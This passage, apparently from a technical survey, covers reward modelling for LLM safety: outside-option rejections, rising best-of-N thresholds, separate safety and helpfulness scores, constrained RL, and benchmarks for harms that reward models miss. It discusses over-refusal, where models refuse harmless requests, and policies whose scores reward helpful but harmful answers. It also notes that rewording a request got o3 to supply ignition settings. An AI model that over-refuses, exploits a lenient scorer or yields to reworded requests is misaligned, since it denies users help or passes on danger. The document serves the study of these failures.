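Some datasets already let annotators record that no response is acceptable. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) let annotators choose "Neither response is valid" when both were so bad that picking a winner was pointless, then excluded those annotations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) first filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, then removed any sample for which even one of its three to five annotators chose that label. Because both projects discarded these rejections, their reward models were not trained on them.

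Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, train on the rejections instead. They treat "none of these" as one more option, which economists call an outside option, and fix its reward at zero. If R(x, yᵢ) is the reward of response i measured against that zero, and there are J responses, then

$$P(\text{choose } y_i)=\frac{e^{R(x,y_i)}}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}\qquad P(\text{reject all})=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{j=1}^{J} e^{R(x,y_j)}}$$

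Suppose two responses have rewards of −0.5 and −1.2. A Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap of 0.7 and predicts that a labeller prefers the first with probability 0.67. If the labeller can also reject both, the predicted probabilities are 0.32 for the first response, 0.16 for the second and 0.52 for rejection. The first response is still twice as likely to be chosen as the second, so the ranking hasn't changed. But adding a constant to both rewards would now change the predicted number of rejections, so the constant can be estimated from the data. A positive reward means that labellers would choose the response more often than they would reject it.

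The meaning of the zero point depends on why labellers reject responses. Rho and Lee let the standard for acceptability vary with the prompt, because people expect more precision from a factual answer than from a poem. A labeller may therefore reject a response for being dull and accept one that is useful but dangerous. For a safety dataset, the instructions should make harm a sufficient reason to reject a response, and labellers should preferably record harm separately from poor quality.

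The formula also assumes that responses aren't too similar. It gives a single response with a reward of −0.5 a 62% chance of being rejected. If a near-copy is added, the predicted chance that the labeller rejects both falls to 45%, even though someone who objects to a recipe for chlorine gas will also object to the same recipe in other words. Rho and Lee acknowledge that similar responses would require a more complicated model.

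Cleaning or rebalancing the data by outcome moves the zero point. For example, discarding half of the rejections at random raises every estimated reward by log 2, about 0.69. The −0.5 response would then score 0.19 and look acceptable. Rho and Lee therefore advise leaving the proportion of rejections as it is and treating a high proportion as a sign that the policy needs better training.

### A test on film reviews

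Rho and Lee's experiment used film reviews and did not test for harm. They trained a Gemma model with 270 million parameters to continue reviews in a positive tone, then gave it the openings of negative ones. They simulated the labeller with a sentiment classifier, which scored each continuation from −1 to 1, and gave rejection a score of 0. They also added random noise to the choices, so the simulated labeller would reject two continuations with the worst possible score only 58% of the time. They trained the reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

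With one sample per prompt, the reward model gave a positive score to 104 continuations that the classifier labeled negative. With the best of 32 samples, these false acceptances rose to 210, even though the average true score improved. The section on how strongly to select for high reward discusses why such errors grow with the number of samples.

To reduce them, Rho and Lee generate responses in batches and stop when the best one so far passes a threshold that rises with the number of samples. They set the threshold using hard prompts, for which the reward model accepts very few responses. With 150 responses per prompt, their statistical test counts a prompt as hard only if at most one of them scores above zero. Let F(r) be the share of responses to hard prompts that score r or less. The threshold τ for N samples solves

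$$F(\tau_N)^N=F(0)$$

If 97% of those responses score zero or less, a single sample has a 3% chance of passing a threshold of zero. To keep that chance at 3% for the best of 16 samples, the threshold must be a score that only 0.2% of the responses exceed. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.599 after 16 samples and 0.748 after 32.

| Method, up to 32 samples | Unacceptable responses passed | Acceptable responses withheld |
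|---|---|---|
| Best of 32, cut-off at zero | 210 | 74 |
| Two batches of 16, cut-off at zero | 225 | 73 |
| Two batches of 16, rising threshold | 63 | 548 |

The rising threshold cut false acceptances by 70%. The improvement came from raising the threshold, since stopping at the first positive score (the middle row) let through slightly more bad continuations than best-of-32. But the rising threshold also withheld a response on 44% of prompts, and most of the responses it withheld were acceptable. That percentage is based on 2,000 prompts, the sum of the counts for each method, although the text of the paper mentions 1,000.

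A test on harmful prompts would need labellers to reject sets of responses as dangerous, and a separate check for dangers they missed. The film-review experiment used the same classifier to label responses and to define which labels were correct, so the classifier could not, by definition, miss a hazard.

### How often every candidate is harmful

Suppose each response to a prompt has a 90% chance of being harmful. If the responses are independent, the probability that all N are harmful is 0.9^N, which is 66% for N = 4 and 19% for N = 16. Under this assumption, sampling more responses makes it more likely that at least one is safe.

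However, responses from one model share its gaps in knowledge. A model that hasn't learned that vinegar and bleach are dangerous together will leave out the warning no matter how many times a developer samples it. The 90% may also be an average over very different prompts. Suppose every response is harmful on four prompts in five, and half are harmful on the fifth. The average is still 90%. But all 4 candidates are harmful 81% of the time and all 16 are harmful 80% of the time, so sampling four times as many responses barely helps.

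Using several models helps if they have different weaknesses. *ContraSafe-VL* takes its nine candidates from nine models to make the responses more varied, but models trained on mostly the same text may have learned the same bad advice.

### What to do when nothing passes

When a deployed model has no acceptable response to show, refusing is the easiest option and avoids giving the rejected advice. But a refusal can leave someone without the help they need, such as a user who has already mixed bleach and vinegar and is coughing. The *BeaverTails* instructions allow for this by ranking an answer with useful guidance as safer than a bare refusal. A strict threshold also leads to refusals of many requests the model could have answered well, as the 548 withheld film reviews suggest.

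Resampling works if the policy sometimes gives a safe answer. If each sample has a 10% chance of being safe, getting a safe one takes ten attempts on average, and at 1% it takes a hundred. Each attempt is also another chance for the reward model to overrate a harmful response, so the threshold for accepting a response should rise with the number of attempts. If the policy never gives a safe answer, the developer has to change something else, perhaps the model.

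Rho and Lee suggest handing difficult customer-service requests to a person. This is sensible when a mistake would be serious and cases are few. But if a service receives ten million requests a day, handing over even one in a thousand would require people with the right expertise to handle 10,000 cases daily.

During training, the simplest option is to drop the prompt. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version of this for DPO in which a judge model scores four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 5. The developers use a pair only if the best response scores above 3 and at least 1 point higher than the other. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) likewise discards pairs whose winner does not meet a fixed safety standard. Both rules keep responses that the judge recognises as harmful from becoming the preferred example, but they also remove the prompts on which the policy most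 needs training. If 90% of the responses to a prompt score 3 or less, all four independent samples will do so 66% of the time, leaving no usable pair. Unless training on other prompts carries over, the policy will keep answering these prompts as before.

When no candidate is acceptable, the developer can add a known safe response from a specialist, a stronger model or an approved set of answers. *TRUER* (2026) makes a similar point about correctness, observing that rejecting a wrong answer may leave the model with nothing to imitate, while accepting a correct alternative gives it a target to learn from. The reward model still has to rank the safe response first, or the developer has to mark it as preferred by hand. The training method also matters, because RAFT and RRHF teach the policy to imitate the winner, whereas DPO may lower the probability of a safe winner along with that of the harmful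 loser. Adding a stock refusal to every set would mostly teach the policy to refuse, so it's worth paying for real answers on subjects where people have legitimate questions.

A developer can combine these options, for example by resampling a few times, adding a specialist's answer during training and refusing in the meantime. The developer can also apply the threshold to a separate safety score, as Meta did for Llama 2.

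All of these measures start only when something flags the responses as unacceptable, so a threshold doesn't help when the harm is missed. If labellers accept the laundry answer, the reward model may learn to give it a reward of 1.5, well above the strictest film-review threshold of 0.748. Calibration on hard prompts wouldn't expose the mistake, because the reward model's own scores determine which prompts count as hard. If all 150 answers that left out the warning scored above the threshold, the laundry question would count as easy.

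## Scoring safety separately from helpfulness

Even when a reward model penalises danger, helpfulness can outweigh the penalty if both are combined in a single score. For example, one answer about whitening laundry might give exact amounts of bleach to add to a vinegar wash, earning 3.0 points for detail and losing 1.5 for danger, for a total of 1.5. Another might only advise keeping the two products apart, earning 1.0 point with no penalty. The dangerous answer scores 0.5 higher. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy from the first section would produce it about 150 times as often as the safe one, if the starting model produced them equally often. A penalty above 2.0 would put the safe answer ahead, but an even more detailed dangerous answer could still outscore it.

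Many developers therefore score helpfulness and safety separately and choose a rule for combining the two. Separate questions also make labelling easier. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The crowdworkers agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, but only 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. PPO training on the overall preferences made the policy notably more helpful, but improved its harmlessness much less than training on the separate labels did.

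### Letting the safety score take over

Meta's rule for its 2023 chat models lets one score replace the other. In *Llama 2* (2023), the team trained one reward model mainly on helpfulness comparisons and another mainly on safety comparisons. It also tagged the training prompts that might draw out unsafe responses. With R_h for the helpfulness score and R_s for the safety score, both between 0 and 1, the combined reward is

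$$R_c=\begin{cases}R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged or } R_s<0.15\\ R_h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Training then converts this number to log-odds, rescales it and subtracts the usual KL penalty. If the dangerous laundry answer has a helpfulness score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.10, its reward is 0.10, and adding detail to make the answer more helpful would not raise it. If the safety score were instead 0.20 and the prompt had no tag, the reward would be 0.9.

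Meta reports that the 0.15 threshold had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on its safety test set. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe responses that the threshold flags. At those rates, in a set containing 1,000 unsafe responses, the threshold would catch 550 and miss 450, and it would wrongly flag about 68 safe ones.

The reward for those 450 depends on the tag. On a tagged prompt, the reward is still the safety score, so an unsafe response that scores 0.3 does badly. On an untagged prompt, the reward is the full helpfulness score. The laundry question would probably be untagged, since nothing about it looks risky. The recall figure also comes from prompts that annotators wrote to provoke unsafe behaviour, which are the prompts most likely to have tags. Recall could be quite different on everyday questions with a hidden hazard,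 where the threshold is the only protection.

Meta's specialised safety model was only slightly better than its helpfulness model at judging safety. It picked the preferred response in 64.5% of Meta's safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model did so in 62.8%. The gap is small partly because the helpfulness model's training data included some safety comparisons. When annotators had called one response significantly better, accuracy was much higher, at 94.3% for the safety model and 89.9% for the helpfulness model. The two models differed more on helpfulness comparisons, where the safety model picked the preferred response 56.2% of the time and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

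Meta found that training with adversarial prompts raised safety scores and reduced the number of responses with very low scores. But the scores came from Meta's own safety reward model, so any harmful response that model failed to detect would have counted as safe.

### Putting a limit on average harm

Dai and colleagues treat safety as a limit to stay within. They train an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second model, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings. Crowdworkers also label each response as safe or unsafe, and a response counts as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. For a pair in which y_h is the more harmful response and y_s the less harmful one, the cost model's loss is

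$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_h)-C(y_s)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(y_h)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_s\,C(y_s)\big)$$

where C is the cost and each label s is +1 for an unsafe response and −1 for a safe one. The first term teaches the ranking. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, which fixes a zero point much as the outside option in the previous section does. Suppose both responses are unsafe and their costs are 0.5 and −0.5. The ranking is right, but the last term still adds 0.97 to the loss until training raises the second cost. In Meta's safety data, both responses were unsafe in 35% of comparisons.

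Ideally, every response the policy could give would have a cost of zero or less. Dai and colleagues consider this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

$$\text{maximise}\quad \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]+d\le 0$$

The developer sets the margin d. Training maximises R − λC, and the weight λ rises while the average cost is over the limit and falls once it is under. At any given moment, the policy is still trained on a single weighted score, so a harmful response can still get the highest score if it is helpful enough. The higher λ is, the more helpful that response has to be.

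An average can also hide severe harm. Suppose 98 responses out of 100 have a cost of −1 and the other two have a cost of +20. The average is (−98 + 40)/100, or −0.58, which is within a limit of zero. Even four such harmful responses in 100 would pass, but five would not. Adding a margin of 1, which lowers the limit to −1, would reject the original policy. But the policy would pass if the cost of its 98 safe responses fell to −2, even if the two dangerous ones stayed the same.

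Missed harms make this worse. If the cost model gives the two dangerous responses a cost of −1, the average falls to −1. Training then lowers λ, which weakens the penalty on the harms that the cost model does detect. The first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of held-out responses as safe or unsafe. In the second and third rounds, after red-teaming had added harder prompts, accuracy was about 85%.

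Dai and colleagues began with Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful responses to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts. After three rounds of training, the figure was 2.45%, and human evaluators also rated the final model as much more helpful. Crowdworkers judged the responses' safety, and their judgements are better evidence than the cost model's scores. But many of the prompts came from the same 14 categories that defined safety during labelling, so the test was not designed to find hazards outside them.

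The team also tried seven fixed weights for cost, from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other. Even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable weight in GPT-4's evaluations. Using a plain safety classifier as the cost was much less effective at reducing harm.

Several later methods keep the average limit but change how they enforce it. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the approach to models that also accept images and tracks a moving average of the cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a form of DPO to avoid the memory and computation needed to train three models. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the model generates its response, without changing the policy's weights.

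### Guarantees and worst cases

A developer has to estimate a policy's expected harmfulness from a sample, and the estimate may be wrong. HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), accounts for this possible error by splitting the data in two. It uses one part to choose a candidate policy and the other to compute an upper bound on that policy's expected harmfulness. The bound holds with a probability the developer chooses. If the bound is over the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

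In the example with 98 safe responses and two dangerous ones, the standard deviation of the costs is 2.94. A rough 95% upper bound on the average cost is the sample average plus 1.645 standard errors. With a sample of 50 responses in the same proportions, that bound is +0.10 and the policy fails. With 1,000 responses, it is −0.43 and the policy passes. The larger sample reduces the uncertainty about the average, but two responses in 100 are still severely harmful.

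A developer can directly limit how often a model causes harm. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of capping the probability of harm at 5%, and compares two kinds of guarantee. One holds with high probability for the specific policy deployed. The other controls expected risk, which is less conservative but allows occasional violations. Both depend on counting harms correctly. If a safety judge detects only 55% of harmful responses, as Llama 2's threshold did, and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 5% means a true rate of about 9%.

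Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, look at the whole range of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts sampled responses from the policy by cost, does the same for the starting model, and compares the two lists position by position. Write Q(q) for the cost at position q, so that Q(0.95) is the cost that 95% of responses do not exceed. RAD requires

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq\;\ge\;\kappa$$

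The plus sign means that only improvements count, κ is the improvement the developer requires, and w sets the weight of each part of the list. Putting all the weight on the few per cent of responses with the highest costs corresponds to conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the worst cases. In the earlier example, the five highest-cost responses out of 100 average 7.4, so a limit of zero on that average would reject the policy.

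The formula counts only improvements, so a policy can pass even when part of the list gets worse. Suppose every response from the starting model has a cost of 0, and the new policy gives 98 of 100 responses a cost of −11 and the other two a cost of +20. With equal weights, the improvement is 0.98 × 11, or about 10.8. That exceeds the κ of 10 that Chittepu and colleagues used, although the worst responses are now far more harmful. They state that their guarantee applies only when no part of the list gets worse, and that training usually comes close to this by the end.

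The RAD experiments used a model with 3 billion parameters. The cost model rated 55% of the starting model's responses safe. The figure was 93% after ordinary Safe RLHF, 97% with the CVaR weighting, 92% with equal weights and 88% with a weighting centred on a single position in the list. The same cost model supplied the training signal, so any harms it misses would not show up in these figures.

GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of responses on HarmBench, which the team had kept out of training. It judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. A version whose weights rise exponentially towards the worst cases did better: it was less harmful on 28.0% and more harmful on 19.9%. Equal weights brought no advantage. These results modestly support concentrating on the worst cases, but the reward model rated the CVaR version less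 helpful than Safe RLHF. If the scoring misses a harm, that response is ranked among the least harmful, where extra weight on the worst cases has no effect on it.

### Checking responses against written rules

A score learned from comparisons comes without reasons. A developer can instead write the safety policy as a list of statements and have a language model check each response against them. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards method, from 2024, breaks a safety policy into clauses to give finer feedback, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues explain in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). A simple reward of this kind is

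$$r(x,y)=R_h(x,y)+\sum_i w_i\,p_i(x,y)$$

where p_i is the probability, according to the language model, that statement i is true of the response, and w_i is the weight the developer gives that statement. Suppose someone asks for help with a burglary. "The response declines" has a weight of +1 and "the response gives usable instructions" has a weight of −3. A polite refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.2 earns 1.2, while instructions with a helpfulness score of 2.5 earn −0.5.

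The developer can see which statement decided the result and can change a rule without collecting new comparisons. But the weights again allow enough helpfulness to outweigh harm, so instructions with a helpfulness score of 4.5 would score higher than the refusal. Like any list of known dangers, the statements would catch the laundry answer only if a developer had written one about bleach and acids.

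A rubric can also grade how serious a harm is. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, have a language model grade responses to harmful requests from 1, for a refusal or no real assistance, to 5, for complete assistance. They grade both the final answer and the visible reasoning before it. For harmless requests, a different scale runs from 1 for a refusal or a useless answer to 5 for a fully helpful one. The reward is

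$$r=\begin{cases}(g_{\text{help}}-1)/4 & \text{for a harmless request}\\[4pt] 0.75\,(5-g_{\text{answer}})/4+0.25\,(5-g_{\text{reasoning}})/4 & \text{for a harmful request}\end{cases}$$

An answer with a grade of 2 after reasoning with a grade of 4 earns 0.625. A refusal earns 0.75 even if the reasoning before it contains the full harmful instructions. Latif and colleagues include the reasoning in the score because users of openly available models can usually read it, but the earlier objection to rewarding reasoning still applies.

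The line of the formula that applies depends on the type of request, and the line for harmless requests doesn't include a grade for harm. The laundry question is harmless, so the answer that overlooks the bleach would receive the maximum reward of 1 if the grader found it fully helpful. On harmful requests, helpfulness doesn't count, so a curt refusal receives the same reward as one that suggests a safe alternative.

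Latif and colleagues used this reward to fine-tune VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, on only 30 training prompts. They report fewer unsafe responses with little loss of accuracy in mathematics. Claude Opus 4.8 graded responses during both training and evaluation, so the policy may have partly learned Claude's preferences. Latif and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet confirmed the gains with an independent judge.

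### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

Refusal training teaches a policy which requests to refuse, so a change of wording can change the outcome. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI give the example of a user who wants the electrical settings for igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's o3 supplied them when the request read like a technical calculation, but refused when the user asked how to light the material and requested the same figures.

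Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the response instead. In a first stage, the policy learns to choose between answering fully, giving general guidance without operational detail, and refusing with a reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

$$r=h\cdot s$$

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the written policy gets a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation gets 0, and borderline cases fall in between. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining a refusal well or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. These are invented scores for responses to a risky request:

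| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions, harm caught | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| General explanation with safer alternatives | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Full instructions, harm missed | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 |

In the first row, no amount of helpfulness could make up for the harm, which solves the problem with adding the two scores. In the last row, the safety score has no effect, so the harmful response keeps its entire helpfulness reward. The full instructions score higher than the general explanation whenever their safety score is above 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63, so the wrong response can rank first even when the judge detects some of the harm.

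The safety score depends on a written policy for the prompt's category, such as illicit wrongdoing, hate or private data, so the laundry answer could get the highest safety score here too.

OpenAI compared safe-completion training with refusal training in two ways. In a controlled experiment, it trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other respects. Three to five people judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

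| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled experiment is the better test of the method, and its main result is that responses became more helpful while staying about as safe. The number of clearly unsafe responses also fell by a third. Automated grading of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT gave similar results. Safety improved when the user's intent was unclear and stayed about the same on openly malicious prompts overall, though it declined slightly on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. The OpenAI team suggests that the additional failures on those prompts were probably less serious.

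On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages exclude safe responses, so they measure how serious the failures were, not how often they happened.

OpenAI tested its own method, and its automated safety grader relied on the same kind of written policy as the training reward. The human reviewers used their own judgement, so they might notice harms the policy leaves out. They considered about one response in ten from the safe-completion models unsafe or borderline unsafe. The prompts were about subjects OpenAI already treated as sensitive, so harms that look like ordinary advice remain largely untested.

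### Grading severity under a changing policy

Grading safety by severity rewards the policy for becoming less harmful even when it can't yet give a safe response. If safety were only 0 or 1, complete instructions and a vague hint could both get a reward of 0, whereas a graded score can give the hint a higher reward. But grading can also favor mild harm. A slightly harmful answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.63, which is higher than the reward for the general explanation in the first table above. A score of 0.7 is also ambiguous, because it might mean a mild violation or a 30% chance of a severe one.

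*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model that reads a written safety policy along with the conversation, so a developer can change the rules without retraining it. To teach the reward model severity, a language model divides each category of harm into narrower types, such as images of severed body parts within violence, and sorts them from most to least severe. It then writes guidelines of increasing strictness. The most lenient forbids only the worst type, the next forbids the two worst, and so on. The same response should get a lower safety score under a stricter guideline, which gives the reward model a training pair without any new human labels.

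A language model may write guidelines that are not in the intended order, so the team checks each pair. It collects conversations that a classifier flags under the more lenient guideline and measures the share that the classifier also flags under the stricter one. The team keeps the pair only if the 95% lower confidence bound on that share is above 95%, which requires at least 59 flagged conversations even with perfect agreement. In a manual inspection of 100 of the pairs that passed, 85% were in the intended order.

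The finished reward model ordered 78% of held-out pairs correctly when they came from one source of conversations and only 65% when they came from another. Jiang and colleagues then multiplied its safety score by a helpfulness score and used the product to fine-tune a policy with 7 billion parameters. They compared it with two other models as the source of the safety score. Averaged over the five safety policies in their reinforcement learning results, which include one for a film producer and one for a public prosecutor, the outcomes were:

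| Source of the safety score | Safety | Helpfulness | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 0.73 | 4.44 | 3.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.90 | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| Configurable reward model | 0.81 | 4.80 | 3.87 |

The configurable model had the best combined score under all five policies, but the policy trained with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was safer in every case. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the Llama-based reward was too conservative, and its low helpfulness supports this. Even so, a combined score can rise while safety falls, and a developer who looked only at that score would not notice. The team did not study whether a policy could learn to exploit gaps in the written rules.

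This reward model can sometimes flag a hazard even when the rules leave it out. Under a strict policy, it flagged 84% of responses that violated one category. When the team deleted that category from the policy, the model still flagged about 72%, presumably because it had learned in training that such content is unsafe. The categories tested had many training examples, so the result gives little reason to expect the same for a hazard that was also missing from the training data.

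### The price of strictness

A developer can make any of these designs stricter by raising a threshold, widening a margin or increasing the weight on harm. This usually leads to over-refusal. Most requests are harmless, so even a small rate of false alarms affects many people. Suppose a service receives ten million requests a day and one response in 1,000 is harmful. A safety judge that catches 90% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would stop 9,000 harmful responses and 99,900 harmless ones each day.

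When the judge is too strict, multiplying the scores teaches the policy to refuse. Suppose a complete and harmless answer has a helpfulness of 1 but wrongly gets a safety score of 0.3. Its combined score is 0.3, so a refusal with good alternatives and a helpfulness of 0.5 beats it. Under Llama 2's rule, only the safety score counts on a tagged prompt, so a bare refusal can beat a useful, harmless answer if the safety model rates the refusal slightly higher. Meta included 10% helpfulness comparisons in the safety model's training data, which made the model more accurate when both responses were safe.

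With Safe RLHF, the pressure to be safe eases once the policy meets the limit, which should reduce unnecessary refusals. But because the limit applies to the average cost, refusals can offset serious harm. In the earlier example, the limit allowed four severely harmful responses in 100. If the policy replaced its safe answers with refusals, and the cost model gave each refusal a cost of −3 instead of the −1 it gave each safe answer, the limit would allow 13.

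Better refusals reduce the loss of helpfulness but don't eliminate it. Safe-completion training rewards explanations and alternatives, and in OpenAI's controlled experiment it raised the helpfulness of safe responses to malicious prompts by more than one point on a four-point scale. *ALTSTEER* (2026) has the narrower aim of making refusals more explanatory and constructive without changing which requests the model refuses. Someone whose harmless question is refused would get a more useful refusal, but still not an answer.

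Developers need to test the trained policy on harmless requests that look dangerous. Jiang and colleagues report good results on two over-refusal benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, but they tested the reward model by having it classify a made-up reply that agreed to each request. That test doesn't measure how often a policy trained on the reward model's scores would refuse.

*Llama 2* reports a test of the policy itself, in which Meta held the helpfulness data fixed at about 900,000 examples and gradually added up to 100,000 safety examples. The average helpfulness score stayed level, but false refusals became more common. With all the safety data, the model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests, which would be 5,000 a day for a service that receives ten million requests daily. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta had chosen because they looked dangerous, such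 as one asking for a recipe for Christmas Crack, a sweet.

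## Testing the reward model for harms it misses

Separate scores, limits and written rules all depend on a model that recognises harm, so developers should test that model before training a policy on its scores. The usual test measures accuracy on held-out preference pairs, but overall accuracy can be high despite mistakes on the few pairs that involve a hazard. Suppose the test set has 900 ordinary pairs and 100 safety pairs. A reward model that ranks every ordinary pair correctly but only 50 of the safety pairs has an overall accuracy of 95%, even though it does no better than chance on the safety pairs.

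Reporting safety separately solves that problem, but a good safety score can still be misleading. In a pairwise test, the safe response has to beat one rival. In best-of-N sampling or reward-ranked fine-tuning, it has to beat all of them. Suppose the reward model is right in 95% of safety comparisons, and the policy writes one safe response and 15 harmful ones. If the errors are independent, the chance that the safe response comes first is

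$$0.95^{15}\approx 0.46$$

so a harmful response wins more than half the time. To give the safe response a 95% chance, the reward model would have to be right in about 99.7% of comparisons.

Errors are probably not independent, because all 15 comparisons involve the same safe response. If the reward model underrates that response, it may lose to many rivals at once. When errors cluster on a few prompts in this way, the safe response comes first more often than the 46% expected from independent errors. In the extreme case, it either beats all 15 rivals or loses to all 15, so it comes first 95% of the time. Pairwise accuracy can't show where a reward model falls between 46% and 95%, so a developer who plans to select from 16 candidates should test it on sets of 16.

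### Safety scores on public benchmarks

*RewardBench* (2024), an early public benchmark, shows that even a separate safety score can hide a weakness. One reward model averaged 89.7% on the benchmark's safety pairs. It scored at least 93% on four of the five parts, but only 62.5% on the fifth, a set of questions that a model should not answer.

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on pairs and longer lists of responses. The harmlessness part used 1,021 prompts, mainly from real conversations with chatbots, sorted into 12 kinds of risk. Fourteen language models of varying ability supplied the responses. GPT-4 Turbo wrote five criteria for each prompt and scored every response on a five-point scale. The team paired responses with different scores, leaving out pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more because they would be too easy. Some pairs contain two harmless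 responses, one better than the other, so a reward model can't do well just by telling refusals from harmful answers.

For the best-of-N test, each list has one winner and at least two losers, and the reward model passes only if it ranks the winner above every loser. These are some of the harmlessness results:

| Model used to judge responses | Pairs ranked correctly | Lists with the right winner |
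|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.4% | 68.2% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 79.5% | 67.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.4% | 51.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.9% | 60.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 66.1% | 29.9% |

All of these models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but the comparison between the columns is still useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Skywork model were almost level on pairs, but the Skywork model picked the right winner from a list much more often. A developer choosing between them for best-of-N would have learned little from the pairwise test. Safety training also led some of the general-purpose models to give neutral verdicts on harmful material, which may have lowered their scores.

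The labels limit what we can conclude from the top scores. Three people who compared a sample of the pairs agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's harmlessness labels 78.0% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the labels more often, perhaps partly because it comes from the same model family as GPT-4 Turbo.

Among the ten best reward models, those that ranked higher on helpfulness tended to rank lower on harmlessness (the correlation between the two rankings was −0.57). The model with the best overall score may therefore be a poor choice for scoring safety alone.

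According to *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), *RewardBench 2* (2025) has 1,865 cases in six groups, one of them safety, and most cases require the judge to pick the best of four responses instead of the better of two. Guessing would be right 25% of the time instead of 50%. Four is still few compared with the 16 or 32 samples common in best-of-N. If errors were independent, a reward model that was right in 95% of pairwise comparisons would pick the only safe response out of four 86% of the time.

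RM-Bench, another public benchmark, covers chat, mathematics, code and safety, and splits safety into requests that a model should accept and requests that it should refuse. Developers should check the results for both, because a reward model that always preferred refusals would get a perfect score on the requests to refuse while getting all the others wrong. A policy trained with it would refuse far too often.

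### Changing the wording but not the meaning

A reward model may rank a pair of responses correctly only because of how the pair is worded. Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Reward Auditor* by altering RM-Bench pairs and measuring the change in the reward model's confidence, which is the Bradley–Terry probability it assigns to the correct choice. If translating a pair cuts the right response's lead from 1.5 points to 0.5, the confidence falls from 82% to 62%. An accuracy test would record no change because the ranking is still correct, but another small alteration could reverse the ranking.

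For each kind of alteration, the team calculates the drop in confidence on every pair and divides the average drop by its standard deviation to get an effect size. An average drop of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.25 gives 0.4. To test whether chance could explain the result, they randomly reverse the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the average drop is at least as large as the original one. If that happens in 4 of 999 trials, the p-value is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. Developers can also set a minimum effect size, so that a reward model doesn't fail over a real but trivial drop.

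The team tested 26 reward models with ten kinds of alteration. On the chat pairs, these six show the range:

| Alteration | Reward models with a significant drop, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Typing errors in the prompt | 11 |
| Irrelevant web link after the prompt | 13 |
| Longer, more detailed responses | 4 |
| Responses reformatted with headings and lists | 9 |
| Key words replaced with synonyms | 20 |
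| Translation into another language | 22 |

The reward models' confidence was much less stable on the safety and chat pairs than on mathematics and code. FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, for example, was very stable on code but not on safety.

Some of these drops may be justified, because replacing a word with a near-synonym can change what a safety instruction means, and a translation can be bad. The audit is useful only alongside an accuracy test, because a reward model that gave every response the same score would have a confidence of 50% before and after every alteration and would pass all ten tests.

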